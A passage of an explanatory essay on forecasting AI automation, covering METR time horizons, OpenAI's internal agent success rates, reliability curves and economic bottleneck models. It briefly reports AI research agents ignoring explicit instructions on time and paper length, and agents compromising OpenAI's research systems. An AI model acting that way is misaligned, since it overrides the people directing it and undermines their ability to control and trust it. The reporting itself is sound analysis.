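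In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a study AI as Normal Technology published in July 2026, agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction. When criticized, they added caveats to their findings and continued along unpromising lines. They also ignored explicit instructions, including instructions about how much time to spend exploring and how long the paper could be.

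A researcher who notices within days that a project isn't working can save months. METR's tasks rarely test this skill, because someone has already decided that each task is worth doing and can be done.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

A company can look at what happens when its staff give real work to AI, instead of designing a test. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), examined requests that the company's researchers made to coding agents. The table shows how often the agents succeeded without help.

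| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The headline of The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) refers to the 46%, which is a large improvement in seven months but far below what METR's tests suggest. With β at 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 88% of tasks in the middle of the shorter band and 79% in the middle of the longer one. The agents in use at OpenAI in October may have been weaker than the best public models of November, but even a ten-hour horizon would imply 75% and 62%.

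Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. On METR's curve, a task with a 25% success rate would be 16 times as long as one with a 79% success rate. Some of the difference may come from length, if coding requests tend to be longer. The rest would mean that a single time horizon for "AI research" hides large differences between the kinds of work it covers.

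OpenAI (2026) explained how it makes such estimates in an earlier report, from September, with the same main title. An AI agent classifies the sessions and judges whether each request succeeded. Difficulty is the estimated time a person would take. OpenAI leaves out requests whose outcome is uncertain and graph points that cover fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

If the November figures use the same method, they are less precise than METR's in some ways. METR timed people on most of its tasks, whereas OpenAI only estimated how long its tasks would take people. An AI judge may also accept work that a researcher would reject. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes many vague requests, and agents may do worse on those. The true success rates could therefore be lower than the published ones. But these are tasks that someone at a real company needed done, with missing context and confusing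 code.

"Unaided" is an important condition because people often step in. In the six months covered by the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction, so the announcement doesn't conflict with a 35% success rate on shorter tasks done alone.

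Some of the agents' ability clearly carries over to real work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them because agents are good at finding faults in the company's research systems. By August, researchers were also using agents much more for technical help and monitoring runs. But high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents produced.

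### Naam's critique of the graphs

Naam uses the data from OpenAI, and similar data from Google, to argue that the best-known AI forecasts are wrong about both present ability and future growth. He compares each company's internal time horizon with the horizon predicted from its models' ECI scores, based on how the ECI relates to METR's horizons. At 80% success, the predicted horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times as long as Google's.

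Naam also estimates that the best model available on September 1 should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Multiplying these by 33 and 41, respectively, gives predicted horizons of six to seven hours for the companies' own models.

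Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than in either *AI 2027*'s forecast or an extension of METR's line, so Naam also concludes that the gap is widening. Naam doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models, but thinks they should now use it.

In an addendum, Naam discusses three possible weaknesses in the comparison: the use of the ECI, the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead, and impossible tasks. Another problem is that researchers change what they delegate.

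**The conversion from the ECI.** A small error in an ECI score becomes a large error when converted to hours. The best ECI score has risen by about 16.6 points a year while time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, so each doubling corresponds to about five points. The conversion would have to be wrong by 25 points to produce a 33-fold gap by itself, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

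By METR's own measurements, the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November. 80% horizons are typically about a fifth as long, or a little over five hours. That is close to the six to seven hours that Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 are based on, but only a fifth of the 26.7 hours used for the ratios of 133 and 177. Part of that difference may come from METR's move to harder tasks, but the larger ratios are much less well supported than the smaller ones.

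OpenAI's estimates may refer to a researcher who knows the company's systems, while METR's times come from newcomers. METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same difference applied here, a 12-minute task on OpenAI's scale would take one to three and a half hours on METR's. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to between twofold and sevenfold, with no change in what the models can do. But the shorter horizon is still the relevant one for predicting when AI can replace experienced staff.

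**Impossible tasks.** Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a bug in another team's system. Benchmark developers try to remove tasks like these. Suppose that 15% of requests of every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones. With β at 0.6, it can do this only for tasks about one twenty-fifth as long as its 50% horizon. If every request were possible, the figure would be one fifth. The impossible requests would therefore make the measured 80% horizon five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only a third shorter. If 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

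A modest share of impossible requests could explain much of Naam's gap, and adding the difference in whose hours count could explain all of it. Whether it does depends on how often OpenAI's researchers fail at the same requests. But a constant share would not make the gap widen, because it would shorten the 80% horizon by the same factor every month.

**Changes in what researchers delegate.** OpenAI says its researchers have been giving agents higher-level and longer tasks over time, which can lower the success rate even as agents improve. Sorting requests by length doesn't fully correct for this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in how vague they are. Suppose agents complete 60% of clear requests and 20% of vague ones, and 80% of requests are clear. Their overall success rate is 52%. If those rates rise to 70% and 30%, but researchers now trust agents enough that only 40%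 of requests are clear, the overall rate falls to 46%.

The bias can also go the other way. Researchers learn what agents are bad at and stop asking for it, which raises the success rate without any improvement in the models. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

OpenAI and Google may not have the best agents. A lead at Anthropic could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the best model from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with its own internal results. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment irresponsible and asks the company to publish what OpenAI has published.

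Tests outside the companies show no sign of a large lead on everyday work. When Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 65%. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

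### Is the gap in level or in growth?

A constant gap between tests and real work only delays the forecast date. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The 100-fold gap for visual computer tasks would delay it by two years.

If ability at work also grows more slowly than ability on tests, the gap widens, and adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast. The table shows how long it would take to reach an 80% horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from Naam's implied figures for OpenAI of 6.6 hours on tests and 12 minutes at work.

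| Line | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 6.6 hours | 3.6 months | 17 months |
| Work, equal growth | 12 minutes | 3.6 months | 35 months |
| Work, slower growth | 12 minutes | 7 months | 68 months |
| Work, much slower growth | 12 minutes | 19 months | over 15 years |

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough estimate of which row is closest. In October, agents succeeded at 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. In March, they succeeded at 23% of tasks half as long. At any success rate between 23% and 35%, the length of task they could do therefore more than doubled in seven months, however exactly success falls as tasks get longer.

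A more precise figure requires fitting a logistic curve to each month's two success rates, with each rate placed at the middle of its band. The 50% horizon then rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. This is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than its long-run figure of seven months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of 19 months (the table's last row).

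The same four percentages support both a gap that widens slowly and one that widens very fast. The difference arises because the October curve is flatter. Agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter task lengths. No task in either band is nearly that short, so the 80% figures are extrapolations. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the steeper curve would have put the 80% horizon at 28 minutes, more than double the March figure, even though the agents would have done worse. The 50% horizon would hardly have changed. OpenAI sorts its tasks into several bands, and results for the shortest ones would give a much firmer answer.

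Naam's evidence that the gap is widening also covers only four months, and those months were unusual. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and moved work into more restricted environments. This may have slowed improvement during the period Naam examined. By the end of that period, researchers were also delegating different work.

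The evidence for a difference in level between test tasks and real work is much stronger than the evidence for a difference in growth. The difference in level appears in OpenAI's and Google's data, Epoch AI's trials and METR's tests of judgment, although definitions may account for much of its size. A difference in growth is still possible. For delegated research, that difference seems moderate at 50% success and remains uncertain at 80%. For work such as choosing a research direction or designing an evaluation, forecasters can't yet compare growth rates, because METR's two grades don't provide a growth rate.

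## At what point on the line would people no longer be needed?

The fourth premise is that machines will no longer need people once the line reaches some height, and that forecasters can find that height. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doubt that anyone can find it. In an online supplement to the book, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they accept that a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they argue that the graph doesn't show what AI will be able to do at a given height, and people usually want to know that rather than how high the line will be in 2027.

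Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A forecaster can extend the trend in perplexity, but nobody can work out in advance how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess. Someone has to run the model to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with the point on the line at which AI could kill everyone, but the same problem applies to the point at which it could do everyone's work.

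### Are hours a better unit?

One reply is that the time horizon, unlike perplexity, has a unit people understand. Cotra argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that human working time is the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive.

The reply works well for short software tasks. A programmer can look at METR's two-hour tasks and judge what it would be worth to have a machine do half of them. It works less well for longer horizons, because nobody has built the tasks that would define them. In a January note for METR, Thomas Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that a model can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it as much feedback as the person would get, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. Kwa writes that "there is no right answer", because METR has no tasks in which a model goes back and forth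 with a person. Most projects that last for months also involve several people, while METR's tasks are all self-contained.

The time horizon needed for full automation also depends on the kind of work, because jobs consist of tasks of very different lengths. Someone who makes coffee all day repeats a task of a few minutes, so a ten-minute horizon at that kind of work might be enough to replace them, while designing a new engine takes months of connected work. Models' current horizons also differ between kinds of work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

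METR rejects the idea that a model with an eight-hour horizon could automate all jobs, even though eight hours matches a working day. One reason is that models performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

Longer horizons also don't reduce human work in proportion. Kwa points out that a model with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but its remaining failures would probably be more complicated. If a person used to step in ten times for six minutes each and now steps in five times for twelve minutes each, the work still takes them an hour.

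### From a work-month to a work-century

Suppose, despite all this, that people would no longer be needed once AI could complete software tasks of a certain length. The table shows how long it would take to reach that length from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, counting 167 hours to a working month and 2,000 to a working year.

| Finishing point | Hours | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
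|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 167 | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| One work-year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Three work-years | 6,000 | 7.8 | 28 months | 55 months |
| 125 work-years | 250,000 | 13.2 | 47 months | 92 months |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. It takes the 27 hours as exact, the doubling time as fixed and the finishing point as given.

The dates in the rows differ less than the hours do. Someone who thinks AI must reach a work-year and someone who thinks it must reach three disagree by 4,000 hours, but at the current pace their dates are only six months apart. A tenfold error in the finishing point changes the date by one year at the faster pace and by just under two at the slower. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky and Soares as long as growth is fast and the forecaster can at least name a range for the finishing point, because a rough finishing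 point would then give a rough date.

However, the range of plausible thresholds is very wide. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used 125 years as a possible threshold for automating programming. With steady exponential growth, Moss's model projected a one-month horizon around September 2028 and a 125-year horizon around July 2032. With accelerating growth, the dates were November 2027 and December 2029. Choosing the 125-year threshold instead of the one-month threshold therefore delays the projected date by nearly four years if growth is steady, but by only about two years if it accelerates.

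The finishing point could be defined by cost instead of task length. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ask when companies could use coding agents to build software they now buy. Their threshold is the point where building a tool costs less than buying it, including the costs of checking it, maintaining it and paying for its failures. More capable agents may make the first version cheaper to write, but it is an open question whether they lower the other costs. Malo and colleagues also extend METR's line, with a doubling time of 129 days, but call the result an extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do. Full automation also depends on cost, since machines must do each task as cheaply as people, and a time horizon doesn't measure cost.

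### How much reliability costs

All the dates in the table are for a 50% success rate, and the horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. GPT-5's horizon, for example, was two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A commenter in tdko's LessWrong thread on these results gives the 95% confidence intervals as one to 4.5 hours at 50% and eight to 65 minutes at 80%.

Those two horizons determine the rest of METR's logistic curve, logit p = β × (log₂ H − log₂ t), where H is the 50% horizon and t is the task length.

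1. At 80% success, the logit is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386.
2. Going from 137 minutes to 25 takes log₂(137/25) = 2.454 halvings, so β = 1.386/2.454 = 0.565.
3. At 99% success, the logit is ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595, so the task must be 4.595/0.565 = 8.13 halvings shorter than 137 minutes.
4. The 99% horizon is 137/2^8.13, or about half a minute.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose that a task is a long series of steps, that the model must get every one right, and that its chance of failing is the same for each minute of human working time. The probability of success is then

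p = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, so h is the model's half-life. It explains why a model that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Solving for t gives t = h × ln p / ln 0.5. For GPT-5, t is 0.322 × 137 ≈ 44 minutes at 80% success and 0.0145 × 137 ≈ 2 minutes at 99%.

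In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the idea of a constant failure rate. He accepted as good evidence another researcher's fit of a Weibull curve, p = 0.5^((t/h)^k), to METR's data. With k = 1 this is Ord's original formula, and with a smaller k the risk of failure appears to fall as a task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, and most were near 0.6. The table compares the three curves for GPT-5.

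| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min | 21 min |
| 90% | 9 min | 21 min | 6 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 min | 7 seconds |

The three values at 80% all lie within the confidence interval, so we can't tell from GPT-5's 80% horizon which curve is right. At 99%, the longest horizon is 17 times the shortest. Ord found a larger gap between the two better-fitting curves, with the Weibull 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic one. The logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull curve more plausible in principle and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

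### Why nobody has measured the 99% horizon

Failures at this level are too rare for METR's tests to measure reliably. If METR gave a model 30 different short tasks, one that succeeds 99% of the time would have a 74% chance of completing them all, but one that succeeds only 95% of the time would still have a 21% chance. Kwa estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and even then a 99% reliable model would fail only about three of them.

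The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If mistakes in the instructions or scoring made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Kwa and colleagues said in 2025 that they could not confidently measure even 95% horizons.

METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, because the 50% and 80% horizons had nearly identical doubling times of 207 and 204 days. If so, requiring 99% success would only delay the forecast date by a fixed amount. But METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve for each model, so they aren't independent measurements. In March, METR (2026) also reported that its estimates were growing more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models failed fewer of its tasks. Correcting one mistake had shortened recent models' 50% horizons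 by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

Experts disagree even about 80% horizons. Moss argued that METR's are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Moss estimated an 80% horizon of about five minutes for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects most of this variation, because METR fits it to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard. A statistician who works with METR built a model similar to Moss's and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspects that Moss's model counts errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. By one recollection, only about 60% of such estimates were within a factor of three of the measured times.

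It is also unclear whether a model's risk of failure falls during a long task. A falling risk might mean that models recover from mistakes and that one that has worked well for a week will probably finish the month. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a success curve can't establish that the risk falls. Suppose that half the tasks of every length have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of ten hours. The model then completes 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A single constant rate that matched the first figure would predict only 4% for the second. The risk is constant within every task, but it seems to fall with time because the long tasks that the model completes are almost all of the easier kind.

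Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. In all four experiments, which used two open models, doubling the number of steps lowered accuracy on the steps both versions shared. The largest single cause seemed to be the longer lists the models had to read. If the same happens in real projects, success on short tasks overstates how well a model will do the same work as part of a long one.

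### How reliable does a replacement have to be?

On GPT-5's logistic curve, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% adds 8.1 doublings, which take 29 months at 3.6 months per doubling and 57 months at seven. If current models have a curve of the same shape, then at the faster pace a one-work-year horizon is 22 months away at 50% success and 52 months away at 99%. The required success rate can therefore change the date more than the choice of a work-month or three work-years as the required horizon, which changes it by 19 months at the same pace.

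But requiring 99% success may be too strict for long tasks, because people don't achieve it either. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take 1.5 hours and more than 20% of tasks that take 12 hours. If their failure rate had been constant over time, their success rate would have halved every 1.5 hours, and they would have completed only 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for 6-hour tasks.) Full automation requires machines to do as well as people, so the threshold for each task should be the human success rate.

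The acceptable success rate also depends on how easily someone can check the result. According to Kwa, tasks where mistakes are serious or hard to detect may need a success rate above 98% to be worth giving to AI. If checking takes a minute, a model that fails half the time may still be useful, because its user can run it again. But running it again helps only when the outcome varies between tries, and on METR's tasks it often didn't.

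Models show another kind of unreliability on very short tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants. Even if errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would have only an 89% chance of getting four questions in a row right.

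These scores are not typical of easy work. Kelly and colleagues started with questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and looked for failures that seem absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The questions also need only one reply, whereas METR's tasks take many steps.

The result still shows a problem with using METR's curve to estimate reliability. On that curve, failures almost vanish as tasks get shorter, so a model with a 27-hour horizon and a β of 0.565 should complete about 99.9% of tasks that take a person ten seconds. The best models do worse than that on questions people can answer at a glance. Some of their mistakes depend on the kind of task rather than its length, so a longer time horizon in software may do nothing to remove them.

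### The AI Futures Project's threshold

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has tried to define an end point for one occupation, software engineering. Its milestone, the Automated Coder, arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's first forecasting model predicted the date by estimating what time horizon such an AI would need and when AI systems would reach it.

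In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that in April Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one. If the horizon grows exponentially at a constant rate, this removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo then assumed. This change and estimates of a faster trend moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

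Kokotajlo changed the threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That was reasonable, because if a model with a horizon of about 12 hours is already very useful, a horizon of less than three years may be enough to replace programmers. But he was judging one model and did not measure the horizon at which companies stop needing programmers. The forecasters had to see what the AI could do before they could say what its height on the graph meant, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

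The threshold might even be infinite. Kwa sees a good argument that AI able to do everything people can do wouldn't fail at any length of task. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the date would depend on how much faster each doubling is than the last. In the accelerating continuation described earlier, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after three years. If each doubling takes 5% less time, that happens after six years, and if it takes 2% less, after 15. Existing data can't distinguish between such similar rates. According to Kwa, changing the setting for this rate in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

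By August, Lifland and colleagues called these "huge weaknesses" of their method. They wrote that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and whether any finite value does. They added two other ways of estimating when the milestone will be reached, based on uplift and revenue, and combined all three in their forecasts. The forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

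| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three methods gave similar dates, which surprised and somewhat reassured the group. But the same people chose the main assumptions for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Lifland's range also covers more than 43 years, and the milestone concerns only programming.

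In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues turned to a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human ones working without AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

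Most of the group's simple extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One of them extends a line for "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Among the runs of the group's full model that matched METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up progress, the median date was February 2027. These methods use quantities other than the time horizon, but someone still has to decide what level of research taste counts as superhuman.

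### What a Superhuman AI Researcher would leave undone

Even if the forecast is right, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would not mean full automation in 2027. The milestone compares AI working alone with people working alone, so AI could reach it while people still add to what AI produces. Suppose that a company's researchers and its AI together produce 100 units of research a year, the AI alone would produce 60, and the best human team without AI would produce 20. The company has passed the milestone, but dismissing its researchers would reduce its output by 40%. Programmers could likewise still be useful after the Automated Coder milestone. In the terms of the Planned Obsolescence post on grades of automation, both milestones are closer to parity than to supremacy.

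The milestone also covers only one occupation. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, and many of their experiments produce a number that shows whether an idea worked. Nurses and roofers do very different work, and the definition doesn't require the AI to do any of it.

A further milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, comes closer to the point where people are no longer needed. It would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Lifland and colleagues describe it as able to automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This definition leaves out manual work, and the AI might also be too expensive for some white-collar jobs, since a company might pay a price for AI research that nobody would pay for bookkeeping.

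The group cares about the Superhuman AI Researcher mainly because it could quickly develop much more capable AI, which might then learn the remaining kinds of work. To predict when all work will be automated, a forecaster would also have to estimate how long that takes, including the time to build machines for physical jobs. The 2027 forecast doesn't include that time.

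## Do automated tasks add up to an automated economy?

The fifth premise is that once machines can do the kinds of task a trend line covers, production no longer needs people. The trend lines in this debate mostly cover software and mathematics. A machine that could do all of those tasks would still leave much work to people, and its effect on the economy would depend on how much the rest of production relies on the work people still do.

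### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that a job takes ten hours, and a new machine does five of them in an instant. The other five hours take as long as before, so the job goes only twice as fast, however good the machine is. In general, if a share s of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Automating 50% of the work makes it 2 times as fast, 95% makes it 20 times as fast, and 99% makes it 100 times as fast. The last few percent therefore add more speed than everything before them. If the automated share rose steadily from zero by ten percentage points a year, the work would go twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine, and after ten years it would take no time. Someone watching only output in year five would see little sign of the speedup coming by year ten.

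Software engineers already face this bottleneck. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan (2026) estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of their work. Doing both instantly would therefore make an engineer 1.5 times as productive. The other two thirds is finding out what customers need, planning, testing, maintenance, and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan thinks these parts may even be growing.

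The effect on jobs is harder to predict, because cheaper work attracts more demand. An employer whose staff become twice as productive can dismiss half of them or sell twice as much. About ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but their number has grown. Translation software came close to human quality almost a decade ago, and Narayanan notes that employment of translators has stayed roughly level. These cases are good evidence about partial automation but not about full automation, because more demand for translation creates work for translators only as long as software can't do the whole job.

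### Weak links

The bottleneck formula assumes that production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels and one engine. A factory that has run out of engines can't build more cars, even if wheels are free. Other kinds of production are more flexible. For example, a restaurant with too few cooks but plenty of ingredients can serve more salads. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the proportions are fixed, and the higher it is, the more easily extra output of one task makes up for a shortage of another.

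Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole American economy. In the simplest version of their model, total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task i:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. A task with infinite output then adds zero to the sum, and total output stays finite because the scarcest tasks limit it. The two Stanford economists call these scarce tasks "weak links".

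Now suppose that tasks making up a share s of all costs become free and unlimited, and nothing else changes. Output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the result is the same as in the bottleneck formula. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes the exponent about 0.43 and the gains smaller. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with this exponent, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti assume that work done at a computer makes up a third of GDP. Making all of it free and unlimited would raise GDP by 19% (their paper gives 18%).

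These results depend heavily on σ. At 0.75, the same automation of computer work would multiply GDP by 3.4, and at 1 it would make GDP infinite. The best evidence for a low value comes from spending on computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Estimates of how easily equipment in general replaces workers mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because they also include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

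Their calculation also holds everything else fixed, so everyone who did the automated work is left idle. If those people and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s). The table includes this case.

| Share of the economy automated | Bottleneck formula | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|
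| 2% | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| One third | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 | 720 |

The economy would probably start near the third column and move toward the fourth. A translator can't rewire a building next month, but over 20 years many young people would train as electricians instead of translators. The weak-links argument is therefore much stronger for the first few years after a wave of automation than for the long run. Even in the last column, output is limited as long as some tasks still need people.

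### How past automation raised growth

Jones and Tonetti also used the model to measure how much automation contributed to past growth. In the model, a company gives a task to machines once they can do it as cheaply as people. The switch saves nothing at first, because machines and people cost the same at that point. The gain comes afterward, because machines keep getting better at the task while people hardly improve. For example, a graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate in 1950 was.

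The quantity they want to explain is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't account for. They divide it into two parts:

TFP growth = b + K × (m − h)

- m is the yearly growth in machines' productivity at the tasks they do.
- h is the yearly growth in people's productivity at theirs.
- K is the share of income that goes to machines and other capital.
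- b is the baseline, made up of h and all other sources of growth.

TFP in American businesses grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. To divide up this growth, Jones and Tonetti needed the share of tasks that machines had taken over. They had an OpenAI research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each decade. By this measure, the automated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. The baseline is then at most −0.1% a year, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With K at 0.35, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2%.

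They then estimated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks, because weak links soon limited the gains from better performance at the old ones. By this logic, a longer time horizon in software raises growth mainly by letting AI take over work that people still do.

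The 87% estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If the true pace of automation was half what the AI tool estimated, machines improved only about 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the method gives no usable figure for the lost growth. Setting σ to 0.1 instead of 0.3 lowers the 87% to 57%. The task lists also include only work that existed in 1950, and the paper is a preliminary draft.

But the same data show that machines can take over many more tasks without greatly reducing workers' share of income. That share fell only from 65% to 58% as machines went from doing a third of the tasks to about four fifths.

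Jones and Tonetti also simulated two rates of future progress. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model breaks down. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve.

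At the slower speed, an economy in which machines will eventually do everything would grow for about 75 years almost exactly like one in which they will get stuck at 97%, so we couldn't tell from GDP which one we live in. The faster speed, which Jones and Tonetti regard as an extreme, is not an upper limit. It is based on decades in which people did the research, so anyone who expects AI to take over research will think it too slow.

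### Mines, chip factories and the last 1%

The work that keeps a civilization running includes many tasks outside the software trend. People mine ore, cut timber, build houses and power lines, run chip factories, repair all of these and look after one another. Jones and Tonetti expect that for decades people will still be the ones who help a patient with dementia through a confused night, run a kindergarten class or rewire a renovated building.

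The same list matters for Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI, which could keep itself running without people. Cotra debated this milestone in Asterisk with Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics. She thinks it will probably arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives.

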